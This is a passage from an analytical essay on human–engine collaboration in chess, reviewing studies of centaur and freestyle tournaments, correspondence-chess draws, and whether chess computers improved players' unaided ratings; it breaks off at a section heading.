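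These tests are also limited because their fixed-effects model compares each player only with the same player at other times. They can show whether players' centaur records worsened as their Elo ratings rose, but not whether grandmasters are worse centaur players than club players are. Adults' ratings usually change slowly, so there is little variation within each player to analyze. The main regression is better evidence because it compared stronger players with weaker ones. Elo barely predicted centaur results in that regression.

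Self-selection could distort that comparison too. In 2005, the average Elo rating was 2,462 in centaur games and 2,487 in conventional games. By 2014, the centaur average had fallen to 1,928. If the best players stopped entering centaur tournaments, chess skill might look less valuable than it is.

The researchers answer this objection well by showing that the findings hold for 2005 to 2008, the early years of the format. They conclude that strong players left because their chess skill no longer gave them an advantage. That is plausible, but the main series of sponsored freestyle tournaments also ended in 2008, so some may have left because there was less prize money.

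A subtler problem is that the players who entered may not be typical. Suppose that chess strength adds 20 rating points in centaur chess and computer skill adds 50, and that half of strong players and half of weak players have computer skill. If all the strong players enter but weak players without computer skill stay out, every weak entrant gets 50 points from computer skill. Strong entrants average 45, with 20 from chess strength and 25 from computer skill. The strong players would do slightly worse on average, even though chess strength helped each of them.

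Similar average ratings in the first year do not rule this out, because ratings do not measure computer skill. But when the researchers added earlier centaur results to the model, which should account for some of the difference in computer skill, the effect of Elo on winning stayed close to zero. This makes a strong selection effect of this kind less likely, though earlier results are only a rough measure of computer skill.

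Krakowski and colleagues quote Kasparov's account of amateurs beating grandmasters in the 2005 freestyle event. They also found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample. Ten of the 12 had studied computer science, data science or software engineering and were working in one of those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their ratings averaged 1,994.

This fits the idea that computing skill matters, but there is no matching figure for the losers. If most entrants were programmers, most winners would be too, whether or not programming helped. The six rated winners averaged 1,994, which is modest by grandmaster standards but almost 200 points above the average for the study's players. Six players are too few to show that chess skill helped, and the six unrated winners may have been weaker, but the figures don't show that winners were poor at chess.

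### How much chess a centaur player needs

A centaur player may still need some chess skill, even if additional skill hardly helps. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) examined this question in response to Krakowski and colleagues, using simulated teams instead of people. Each team paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person rated about 1,900, with Leela Chess Zero, which had learned by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead, and the two were almost equally strong in the first experiment.

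Whenever the two programs recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The teams played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish. Maia alone scored 40 points per 100 games, and Leela alone scored 35. The team scored 48 when the manager was another Stockfish that searched only one move deep.

A far stronger manager hardly improved on this. A managing engine that searched 15 moves deep would have scored 94 playing its own moves, but no version of the managing engine raised the team's score above about 50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that an expert manager picks moves that would be best if it played the rest of the game itself, but weaker players have to follow them up.

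The best practical manager was a neural network trained only on the results of the team's games. Its input was the position, without the two suggested moves, and its team scored 54. Knowing when each partner was likely to do better evidently mattered more than being a stronger player. The network had still acquired some knowledge of chess. It gave more weight to pieces under attack than to others, although it was never taught how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a manager needs at least some knowledge of the game.

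The conclusion is reasonable, although a network that learned some chess may not have needed that knowledge, and simulated partners may behave differently from people. The conclusion also fits the tournament data. Additional Elo points were of little use to the players in that study, but most of them already knew chess well, so we can't infer from this how a beginner would do.

### A similar test with language models

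*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) also separated people's ability to work alone from their ability to work with AI. In the study, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or a smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8B. A statistical model estimated both abilities for each person, adjusting for question difficulty.

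As in chess, ability with AI was partly a separate skill, but people who did well alone also tended to do well with AI (a correlation of 0.34). The correlation was 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, because the researchers could measure their solo ability more precisely. Solo ability still mattered a little under half as much with AI as without it, whereas Elo hardly mattered in centaur chess.

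The gap in ability between people and machines may explain much of the difference. Participants answered 55.5 per cent of the questions correctly on their own, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 39 per cent for Llama, so their own knowledge was often useful. The chess engines, by contrast, were rated more than 1,300 points above the players. Krakowski likewise said, in the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*, that AI cannot fully replace people in business because business conditions are complex and changeable.

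Noise in the measurements may also matter. If the 905 centaur games were spread evenly over all 112 players, each would have about eight, and with so many draws, eight games measure skill only roughly. This noise could hide a moderate relationship between Elo and human–machine capability. It is a less convincing explanation for the main finding that Elo barely predicted centaur results, because Elo ratings usually draw on many more games.

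Unlike the chess study, Riedl and Weidmann's study also had a record of what people did when they worked with the AI. Language models rated each person's messages for signs of considering what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not when working alone. The same person's ratings also varied from question to question, and the AI gave better answers when they were higher. This points to a specific skill, but the study cannot establish that the skill caused the better results, because a message that explains a problem clearly may get a good answer whether or not its author considered the AI's point of view.

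### Whether the players improved on their engines

Krakowski and colleagues did not test the same engines alone against the same opponents, so their results do not show that a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone. Players with high capability scores may just have overruled good engine moves less often than their rivals did.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared freestyle teams with engines playing alone in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 update of an earlier study. He used Stockfish 4 to grade games from the eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and from engine-only events of the same period. One comparison included 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines, each covering at least 100 moves. If the two groups had played equally well, freestyle entrants should have taken about half of the top places.

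When Regan ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. But when he ranked them by the average size of their errors, freestyle entrants took slightly less than half of the top places. Average error is probably the better measure of quality, because a move can differ from Stockfish's first choice and be just as good.

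The engines with the lowest average error also had more time than the freestyle players. They played in CEGT matches, where each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. Regan's grading engine spent much less time on each move than the players had. He argues that it could still detect differences in overall quality, but it may have missed the rare moves where a person improved on a strong engine's choice.

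Any such improvement probably became harder to achieve as engines got better. Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated their simulation with stronger versions of Leela while keeping Maia the same. At first, teams run by either the expert manager or the trained network still outscored Leela alone, but neither team did once the gap in strength between Leela and Maia grew larger. Tests with an idealised manager that could simulate the opponent's replies showed that Maia still had valuable moves to contribute, but only a few, and the other managers could not identify them.

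## What tournaments open to any mix of humans and engines showed

In 2005, people working with ordinary computers outplayed some of the strongest chess machines in the world. By 2017, an engine playing alone had won a major freestyle tournament. In the world correspondence championship, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nobody won a game on the board in the last completed final, and nobody has so far in the current one. People seem to have stopped visibly improving on engines' play sometime in the 2010s, although a very small human contribution might not show up in the results when so many games are drawn.

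### Kasparov's match in León

Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers a month before their 1998 match in León, where both had an engine and they drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, since either player could check a move for blunders. He also thought human creativity had mattered more than usual, though the clock left the players little time to consult their computers.

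Ten games are too few to confirm this. A player who averages 70 per cent against an opponent, with 40 per cent of games drawn, will fail to win a six-game match about one time in eight. The play-off does fit Kasparov's explanation, since he won it in a five-minute game that left no time to consult engines. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Polhill (1998) called the whole match "utterly futile" and the play-off its only decent game.

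Later matches in León were also between elite grandmasters. Viswanathan Anand won in 1999, 2000 and 2001, then lost to Kramnik in 2002. Because only top players took part, these events could not show whether a weak player who was good with engines could beat a strong player who was not.

### The 2005 freestyle tournament

The first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, held online in May and June 2005, let anyone enter with any kind of help. About 50 teams from 20 countries played a qualifier. Nine advanced to the main event, where titled players and well-known computer teams joined them. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move.

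Hydra, the machine that would beat Michael Adams later that month, entered in two versions. The smaller one played alone and scored 3½ out of 8. The larger one played with some human intervention and scored 4. Neither reached the quarter-finals, and mistakes by Hydra's operators contributed to the poor results. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. The only unaided machine among the eight, Dieb Fritz, lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer.

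The remaining quarter-finalist was an anonymous team called ZackS, which had won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main event with 6½ out of 8, both times by a full point. There were rumours that Kasparov was behind it. After the final, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the players as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1,685 and 1,398. Without help, Cramton could expect to score about one point in 100 games against a 2,500-rated grandmaster. The pair had just beaten the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a colleague rated above 2,600, by 2½–1½.

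The final had only one decisive game, so it is weak evidence by itself. But ZackS had already scored 12½ out of 15, including eight games in the main event, and then won two knockout matches. Luck is unlikely to explain all of that.

Kasparov's explanation became the best-known lesson of freestyle chess. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had beaten a strong human with a machine and an "inferior process". Two weak players did beat grandmasters when both sides had engines, but nobody measured any team's process separately from its results, so the results don't show that process was the reason. The winners also had three computers and a well-prepared opening. Chess strength was still useful, since grandmasters took the next three places.

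### Arno Nickel against Hydra

Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, provided better evidence that a person could add something to an engine. In September 2004 he started two correspondence games against Hydra, using engines himself, and he won both after about six months. Neither Nickel nor his engines would have been expected to beat Hydra alone. His over-the-board rating has never exceeded 2,128, and his engines were probably too weak to beat Hydra, which had defeated Shredder 8, a leading commercial program, 5½–2½ the month before the games began.

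Nickel picked openings that led to slow, strategic games. He says in *Hydra*, in his notes to one game, that he chose the French Defence partly to surprise the machine. Hydra could examine about 40 million positions a second, but he thought speed mattered little in quiet positions. He said in ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005) that deeper calculation would not correct the machine once it had "got the wrong idea".

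Nickel later drew a third game against the faster version that had beaten Adams. His result is suggestive but not conclusive, because an equally strong player who draws half the games would still score at least 2½ out of 3 about 11 per cent of the time. He was also too optimistic about what people could do without engines, predicting before the London match that Adams could draw with Hydra or even beat it.

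### What the people contributed

In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton and Stephen said they usually started with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from a consensus among the engines. Each of them explored different lines, and when one of them found something promising, they compared the evaluations of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had learned how each program evaluated particular kinds of position, which helped them decide which one to trust. This skill is useful when engines are about equally strong and make different mistakes, but when one engine is much better than the rest, a person choosing between them will usually do best to follow it.

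They also directed the engines' search. An engine that stops searching ten moves ahead will miss a disaster on the eleventh, a problem known as the horizon effect. A person can play a line forward on the board and restart the search from there. Jon Edwards, an American who won the world correspondence championship in 2022, was still doing something similar. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he describes a piece sacrifice that the computer rated favorably only after he made it evaluate the consequences. But better engines search further on their own, so a person has to spend more time to find each case where they are wrong.

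Early engines were also weak at long-term planning. When Kosyrev beat Dieb Fritz, the machine let its pawns get stuck on squares that blocked its own bishop, and the game ended some 30 moves later in an endgame that suited Kosyrev. Edwards says on the podcast Back in America that people still outplay engines when the pawns are locked in place for a long time. His example is a plan to shift a single pawn that took months to carry out. If he is right, humans still have this advantage, but using it now takes far longer than the one-hour game a grandmaster needed in 2005.

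Opening preparation decided the 2005 final. Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of online engine games, and in an old correspondence game he had found a strong pawn advance that opening books did not recommend. Dobrov faced it in the third game and lost. Today an opponent can check such an idea with a free engine far stronger than anything available in 2005, so these surprises are harder to find. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that opening research is still joint work between people and engines, but the article promotes a database that ChessBase sells.

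The amateurs also managed their time well. They noticed that Dobrov played his first moves instantly and then slowed to two or three minutes a move, and guessed that he had run out of prepared moves. They used the time they had saved to study the position. At move 23, nearly every engine they consulted recommended a pawn move, but they chose a queen move and went on to win, though that does not prove the queen move was better. People can also lose time comparing programs or arguing with a partner, which an engine playing alone does not do. The pair admitted that in very complicated positions they often couldn't work out what to do before they had to move.

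### Later freestyle events

The amateurs' success did not start a trend. Hydra returned in April 2006 as the winning team's engine, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). Vasik Rajlich, a strong player who had written the engine Rybka, came second. The sixth tournament, in June 2007, had 112 entrants from 30 countries. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that a 32-processor machine playing alone won the qualifying stage. Rajlich won the final.

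Seven teams won the eight PAL/CSS tournaments, and only Rajlich won twice. ChessBase reported that the eighth, in April 2008, had more than 90 players and that none of the earlier champions reached the final. This turnover suggests that no team had a large and lasting advantage. Earlier success could still have had the modest effect that Krakowski and colleagues found in centaur games, because chance strongly affects the result of a short tournament.

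Eros Riccio, an Italian correspondence player, won the eighth tournament. In July 2009 he also beat a cluster of 55 computers running Rybka, so a person with an engine could still defeat much more powerful hardware, at least sometimes. In 2017 the engine Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human–engine team came third. One tournament is not enough to establish when humans stopped contributing, but unaided machines had not come close to winning in 2005.

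### The draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is the longest test, because the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines and games last for months or years. In one ICCF event that began in 2024, each player started with 50 days and received five more for each of the first 50 moves. A player who can improve on an engine with enough time and effort should be able to do so here.

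Champions have nevertheless won fewer and fewer games. The table combines the standings in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* with the results of two later finals. Each final had 17 players, who each played 16 games.

| Final | Years | Champion's score | Champion's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | 11 | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 9½ | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 9 | 2 |
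| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 8½ (ten players) | 1 each, after an opponent's death |

In the 32nd final, which Edwards won, 119 of the 136 games (87.5 per cent) were draws. The blogger Tartajubow (2025) writes that human errors decided some of the other games. Edwards tied for first with three other players and took the title on a tie-break. In the forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*, a sceptic pointed out that one of Edwards's two wins followed an opponent's transcription error and the other came against the player who finished last.

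No game in the 33rd final was won through play. According to ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), 126 games were draws and the other ten were forfeits after the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died. The ten players who received those points shared the title. In the 34th final, 54 per cent of the games had finished by August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). With 15 players and 105 games, that makes about 57 draws. People are failing to show that they improve on their engines, and differences between players have stopped deciding games at this level.

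Some current rules discourage draws or help to separate tied players, although it is unclear whether the rising number of draws prompted them. The 2024 event limited each player to one draw offer every ten moves. ICCF tie-breaks now look first at the number of wins, whereas the standings of the 24th final did not list wins. Even in Chess960, which removes most opening preparation, the organisers of a correspondence final that ended in June 2026 added a tie-break that favoured the player with the lower rating, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026). Despite the draws, Tani reports that entries for the preliminary stage of the world championship rose by almost 23 per cent in 2026.

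Edwards denies that anyone could match the top players by running Stockfish on a laptop. He says draws are so common because every correspondence grandmaster has learned to work with engines and makes a "mammoth investment in human time". He runs his own server and trains neural networks on the best correspondence games. But Tartajubow reports drawing two games against an international master while testing an engine. Edwards would need to explain such results, though two games against someone below world championship level do not refute him.

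### Worthless help or near-perfect play?

The draws may be due to human help having become worthless, so that the finalists are in effect copies of the same engine. One contributor to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing. Or some people may still improve on their engines, but both sides play so well that the improvement hardly ever changes a result. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and a player can win only if the opponent makes a serious enough mistake.

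Skill can matter even when most games are drawn. It clearly matters in unaided chess, yet The Spectator noted that fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner.

A small human contribution would also be very hard to detect. Suppose that an engine left alone makes a losing mistake in 2 per cent of its games, and that a careful user prevents half of these. Against unaided engines, the user would then win 2 per cent of games, lose 1 per cent and draw the rest, scoring 50.5 points per 100 games. A finalist plays 16 games, but the user's lead over an even score would take about 1,200 games to reach twice its standard error.

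A better test would start from unbalanced positions, as the Top Chess Engine Championship already does to reduce draws between engines. Organisers could choose positions from which White wins half the games and draws the rest when an engine plays both sides. A human–engine team would play each position against that engine twice, once with each colour, so that neither gained an overall advantage from the starting position. If the team won 55 per cent of its games as White and drew 55 per cent as Black, it would score 52.5 points per 100 games. About 400 games would distinguish this from an even score.

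Both sides would also need the same computing power and time, or the team might win only because it had a bigger server. Custom networks like Edwards's complicate this, because choosing the training games is a human contribution but the training uses computing power. Sharp, tactical positions would favour the engine, so a fair test of Edwards's claim would also have to include some positions with locked pawns. If the team still did no better than the engine alone, the case that human help is now worthless would be much stronger.

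### Tyler Cowen's forecast

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. He argued that people who were good at working with intelligent machines would prosper, even if they were not the leading experts in their field. But in chess itself, he thought in 2013 that it was already becoming hard to see any major advantage for human–engine teams over engines alone, and he doubted they would keep a significant one for much longer.

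Kasparov still disagreed in 2017, when he told Cowen that a team with the right human operator could beat the best computers. Zor's victory that year and the correspondence results since support Cowen's view, although such teams could still have an advantage too small to show up in the scores.

Skill at handling engines was therefore visibly valuable for perhaps ten years. It also paid modestly, with the eight PAL/CSS tournaments awarding about €132,000 in total between 2005 and 2008.

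## A natural experiment: chess computers reached Western Europe before the Soviet Union

In the tournaments described so far, players could consult engines during the game. Far more people practise against engines and then play without them. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) tested whether such practice improves unaided play. They studied the years when chess computers were widely sold in Western Europe but hardly available in the Soviet Union. Access to the machines raised players' Elo ratings by about 11 points on average, and weaker players gained the most. The gain is small, and the estimate compares two regions that differed in many other ways.

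### Two regions and two dates

Because keen players are more likely to train with machines, Gaessler and Piezunka compared players by region instead of by whether they bought a chess computer. In 1977, Fidelity Electronics began selling the first commercial chess computer in the West. Worldwide sales were about 300,000 in 1979 and 1.4 million in 1981. A Western embargo on electronics kept nearly all such machines out of the Soviet Union until about 1989, so players' access to them depended mainly on where they lived. Economists call this a natural experiment because events outside the researchers' control divided people into groups, much as an experimenter would.

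The study covers more than 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games, according to *Training with AI*, a project page from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. An earlier working paper, also titled *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, March 2023), gives similar figures in its data section but more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million games in its introduction. The detailed results below come from the working paper.

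Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of chess computers by subtracting Soviet players' average rating gain after 1977 from Western players' average gain. Subtracting the Soviet gain is necessary because players everywhere were also learning from new books and opening theory. The method compares gains rather than ratings after 1977 because the two groups may have differed all along. Suppose the average Western rating rose from 2,150 to 2,180 while the average Soviet rating rose from 2,250 to 2,269. Western players gained 30 points and Soviet players 19, so the estimated effect of chess computers is 11 points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without the machines.

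The study applies the same idea to individual players with the regression

y_it = α_i + β × access_it + age_it + δ_t

where y_it is the rating of player i in year t. The constant α_i differs for each player, so the regression follows the same people over time. The age term allows for the usual rise and decline over a career, and δ_t covers anything that affected all players in a given year. Access is 1 if people in the player's region could buy chess computers that year and 0 if they could not:

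| Years | Western players | Soviet players |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1976 | 0 | 0 |
| 1977–1988 | 1 | 0 |
| 1989–2000 | 1 | 1 |

The effect of access, β, is therefore estimated from two changes. In 1977 Western players gained access, and Soviet players were the comparison group. In 1989 Soviet players gained access, with Western players as the comparison group.

Gaessler and Piezunka also ran an event study, which estimates the gap separately for each year:

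y_it = α_i + Σ_k β_k × (West_i × year_k) + age_it + δ_t

Each β_k is the difference between Western and Soviet players in year k, compared with the difference in a baseline year before 1977. If chess computers caused the improvement, these numbers should be close to zero until 1976, positive from 1977 to 1988, and close to zero again once both regions had the machines. The results followed this pattern.

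### An average gain of 11 points

The estimate of 11 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 17. Suppose two players have the same rating, so that each has an expected score of 0.500, and one of them then gains 11 points. That player's expected score becomes

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400)) = 0.516

which is 1.6 more points per 100 games.

This is a difference in the level of players' ratings, not a yearly gain. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of competitive programmers, describes it as roughly 11 points a year. Over the 12 years when only Western players had access, that would have added up to 132 points, but the event study never shows a gap much above 40. A separate regression in the working paper estimates that access raised players' yearly progress by about 4 points.

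The gap grew during the 1980s. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that this happened because more people were buying chess computers and the machines were getting better. Both explanations make sense. The first models played like amateurs at best, and the players in the sample had ratings of at least about 1,800, so few of them could have learned much from a machine in 1977.

The effect is also positive for each change in access alone. It is 14 points in data from 1970 to 1988, which include only the Western change, and 9 points in data from 1977 to 2000, which include only the Soviet change. The working paper reports a third check, for 1985 to 1995, with an effect of 11 points. However, its numbers of players and observations exactly match the full-period totals in another table, so the researchers may have forgotten to restrict the dates.

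Ratings were the main measure of performance, but the study used others too:

| Measure | Estimated effect of access | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | +11 points | +5 to +17 |
| Average centipawn loss, all games | −0.36 | −0.95 to +0.23 |
| Average centipawn loss, games as White | −0.71 | −1.38 to −0.04 |
| Average centipawn loss, games as Black | −0.38 | −1.24 to +0.48 |
| Chance of beating a player from the other region | +6 percentage points | +4 to +8 |

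The result for centipawn loss is weak: the estimate is in the expected direction, but the interval includes zero. The measure may be too noisy to detect such a small effect. A chart in the working paper suggests that ratings fall by very roughly 20 points for each additional centipawn of average loss. A gain of 11 rating points would then reduce the loss by only about half a centipawn, which is also within the interval.

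Gaessler and Piezunka separated the games by colour because early machines always opened the same way when they had White. This made them more useful for practising with White, so people who trained with them should have improved more with that colour. The estimated effect is larger for White, as predicted, but the difference between the colours is not statistically significant (the p value is between 0.1 and 0.2). The researchers conclude that the pattern rules out many explanations unrelated to technology, which is too strong a claim for a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate for all games is also smaller than either of the separate estimates, probably because the separate regressions leave out about 19,500 player-years (one player's record in one year). This suggests that the choice of sample matters a good deal.

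The result for games between Western and Soviet players is clearer. A rise of 6 percentage points in the chance of winning adds 3 points per 100 games if the extra wins would otherwise have been draws, and 6 if they would have been losses. For evenly matched players, this corresponds to a rating gain of 21 to 42 points. Both measures indicate that access helped, but this gain is two to four times the main estimate.

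### Weaker players gained more

A player who can predict a machine's replies will learn little from it. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore expected the benefit to depend on whether the machine was stronger than the player. They compared each player's rating with that of the best chess computer on sale in the same year. Access helped players more if the machine was stronger, and this additional benefit grew as the machines improved. *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance*, their article for a general audience, compares this to a grammar checker, which helps non-native speakers more than native ones.

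The working paper's figures suggest that players stronger than the machines also gained something from access, although the paper sometimes describes the gains as "confined" to weaker players. At the reference level of machine strength, access added about 15 points for players stronger than the machine and a further 38 for weaker players. These are not simple averages for the two groups, since both totals exceed the overall average of 11. The very best players probably gained little at first. Bilalić and colleagues (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, write that the early models were of "little value to elite players" and that this changed in the 1990s, when home computers could run much stronger programs.

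The researchers tested this finding by assuming the machines were 250 or 500 points stronger than they were. This put many players in the wrong group, and the additional benefit shrank and often became indistinguishable from zero, as it should if the machines' real strength mattered. A problem remains because the same year's rating determines both a player's result and group. Someone who has a bad year may fall below the machine's rating and count as a weaker player. Because this happens in both regions, comparing them should remove some of the distortion, but grouping players by an earlier rating would have been safer.

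The gap between stronger and weaker players widened in both regions during the 1980s, but less in the West. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings rose by 7.1 points among Western players and by 14.8 among Soviet players. Chess computers may therefore have slowed the growth of the gap without reversing it, which would be consistent with weaker players gaining more from them. Later research, however, has found that the gap widens among people who use engine feedback online.

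The comparison of spreads is not strong evidence by itself, and the working paper reports no significance test for it. According to the text, the comparison follows the same players through the decade, but a note under the charts describes one group active in 1980 and another in 1988. If the groups contain different people, new players could explain the result. The average Soviet rating fell by 18.9 points between the two groups, while the Western average rose by 7.3. Many weak newcomers in the Soviet Union would have lowered the average and widened the spread there, even if chess computers had no effect in the West.

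### Machines as training partners

Gaessler and Piezunka argue that chess computers helped players because they respond to every move and are available at any time. Books are easy to get but cannot respond to a reader's moves. Strong human opponents are scarce and may learn little from playing someone weaker. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore argue that players with few human opponents should have gained the most from the machines.

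The researchers had no record of how often people practised together, so as a substitute they used the number of chess events per player in each country over the previous five years. In a country with an average number of events per player, access to chess computers was worth about 12 points. In a country one standard deviation above the average, the benefit was about 3 points smaller, or a quarter less. This fits the theory, although countries with many events may also differ in wealth or in the quality of their coaching. When the researchers split the sample into places with many and few events, the benefit of a strong machine was larger where there were fewer events, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

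Players who had access to a machine stronger than themselves also entered fewer tournaments. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that some people had entered tournaments mainly for practice and could now practise at home. But some players may have found it more convenient to play a computer for fun than to travel to tournaments. In a 1987 survey of West German players, about half gave entertainment as the main reason to buy a chess computer.

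Yao suggests that this kind of practice might work better than some uses of AI today because a chess computer replaces the opponent, so learners still have to choose every move themselves. A coding assistant, by contrast, can write a working program for someone who does not understand it. Chess players also could not rely on computers in tournaments, where they were banned.

Chess computers were still an imperfect replacement for human opponents. People sometimes make terrible moves because they are tired or distracted, and a good player has to notice and punish these mistakes. Computers made fewer of them, so people who trained with computers may have had less practice at punishing them. To test this, Gaessler and Piezunka looked at 93,306 games between Western and Soviet players. They counted a move as a blunder if its centipawn loss was in the worst tenth.

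Players with access to chess computers were more likely to win than players without access, by 7.7 percentage points when the opponent had not blundered and by 4.9 points when the opponent had. An opponent's blunder therefore raised the chance of winning less for players with access (29.6 points) than for players without it (32.4 points; p ≈ .03 for the difference).

Poor training in punishing mistakes is one explanation for the smaller advantage. Another is that better players are more often winning before the opponent blunders, so the blunder makes less difference to the result. A fairer test would compare how well the two groups played immediately after a blunder, from equally good positions. If the researchers are right, a training program that sometimes made humanlike mistakes would be a better teacher, as they suggest. Maia, which was trained on human games, is closer to such a program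 than the chess computers of the 1980s were.

### Having access and using it

The study records where players lived, not whether they owned or used a chess computer. Gaessler and Piezunka argue that their estimate is therefore probably too low, because the Western average includes people who never used one. The 1987 survey estimated that about 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players, or 17 per cent, owned a chess computer. If the same share of the study's tournament players owned one, and only owners benefited, an average gain of 11 points would mean a gain of about 65 points per owner. If half of the tournament players used one, the gain would be 22 points per user.

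These calculations assume that the regional comparison is otherwise correct and that chess computers did not affect players who didn't use them. But playing against club mates who trained with computers might have improved those players' skill or lowered their ratings.

Some Soviet players also had access before 1989. A factory in Leningrad was making a chess computer by 1986, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Elektronika IM*. Chess Computer UK's *Intellect -02*, a collector's page, estimates that about 8,000 of another Soviet model were made between March 1986 and 1992. That was tiny compared with Western sales, and the 1988 chess cartridge that the collector tested was an exact copy of a weak Western program. The working paper says that neither the Soviet Union nor its allies made a competitive machine. But East Germany made a range of chess computers, according to Chess Computer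 UK's *Elektronika IM*, and some could have reached Soviet players. Any such access would have made the two groups more alike and the estimated effect smaller.

### Other changes in Soviet chess

Much else changed in the Soviet Union around 1989. Borders opened, and the country broke up by the end of 1991. Players could travel to more foreign tournaments and buy Western books, which may have helped them catch up without chess computers. Other changes, such as the emigration of strong players and coaches, could have had the opposite effect.

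The researchers' best reply is the timing, since another explanation would have to account for both Western players pulling ahead after 1977 and Soviet players catching up after 1989. Two separate causes could still have produced this pattern, such as better coaching in the West in the late 1970s followed by easier travel for Soviet players. The event study shows no clear difference in trends before 1977, but fewer than 10,000 of its roughly 170,000 player-years come from that period, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

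Gaessler and Piezunka also added a separate term for each region in each year. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all Soviet players or all Western players equally, such as a general improvement in coaching. The additional benefit for players weaker than the machines barely changed, from 38 points to 40. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of regional averages, but it would still be misleading if some other change, such as new training for beginners, had helped weaker players in one region more than stronger ones.

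Even if chess computers and their software caused the improvement, some of the effect attributed to playing against them may have come from their other uses, particularly in the 1990s. The working paper quotes Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion, on the tools he lacked while growing up in Russia. These included tireless sparring partners, but also opening books, collections of games and perfect play in some endgames.

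The published margin of error is probably also too narrow. It accounts for correlation between one player's results in different years, but it is calculated as if different players' results were independent. Access to chess computers changed only twice, each time for a whole region. Anything else that affected all Soviet players in the same years would shift the estimate, however many players were in the sample.

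### Ratings from different pools

Because Elo ratings are relative, Western players could raise their ratings as a group only by taking points from players elsewhere. The 11-point estimate may therefore miss part of a general improvement in the West.

Newcomers can distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose many young Soviet players entered tournaments in the 1980s with ratings below their true strength. Established Soviet players would lose points to them without playing any worse, and Western players would appear to have improved by comparison.

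Gaessler and Piezunka answer that Western and Soviet players often met in international tournaments before 1989, which helped keep the two sets of ratings comparable. Yet in a technical appendix to the working paper, they call Elo "not suitable for our analysis" because the data span decades and many countries. Centipawn loss avoids this problem, but the result for that measure is imprecise. Games between the two regions address the problem better because the outcome is a win rather than a rating. But the kind of Soviet player who could travel abroad may have changed around 1989.

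More recent data show that ratings can miss a change that players share. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied 3.9 million slow games played between 2015 and 2023. The share of draws rose from about 24 to 28 per cent after September 2020, when Stockfish 12 became the first version of that engine to use a neural network. Ratings changed little, with the median falling from 1,951 to 1,928. Stronger players draw more often, so the researchers estimated which earlier ratings would have produced the new results. By this measure, players rated 2,000 after the pandemic performed like players rated 2,144 before it, and those rated 1,700 like players previously rated 1,906.

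This would mean that weaker players again gained more. But the researchers could not observe who used engines, and the pandemic may have changed how people prepared or how willing they were to accept a draw. Among pairs of players who had met both before and after the pandemic, the stronger player's expected score hardly changed, though it should have fallen if weaker players had been catching up.

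## Who uses engine feedback online, and who improves

Chess websites offer a free engine that grades every move once a game is over. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,251 people who could use such a service whenever they liked. Those who reviewed their losses went on to play slightly better, and those who reviewed their wins went on to play slightly worse. In the latest version of the study, both associations disappear after adjusting for differences in motivation. That adjustment has serious weaknesses, though, so it remains uncertain whether the reviews teach people anything.

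### How the study worked

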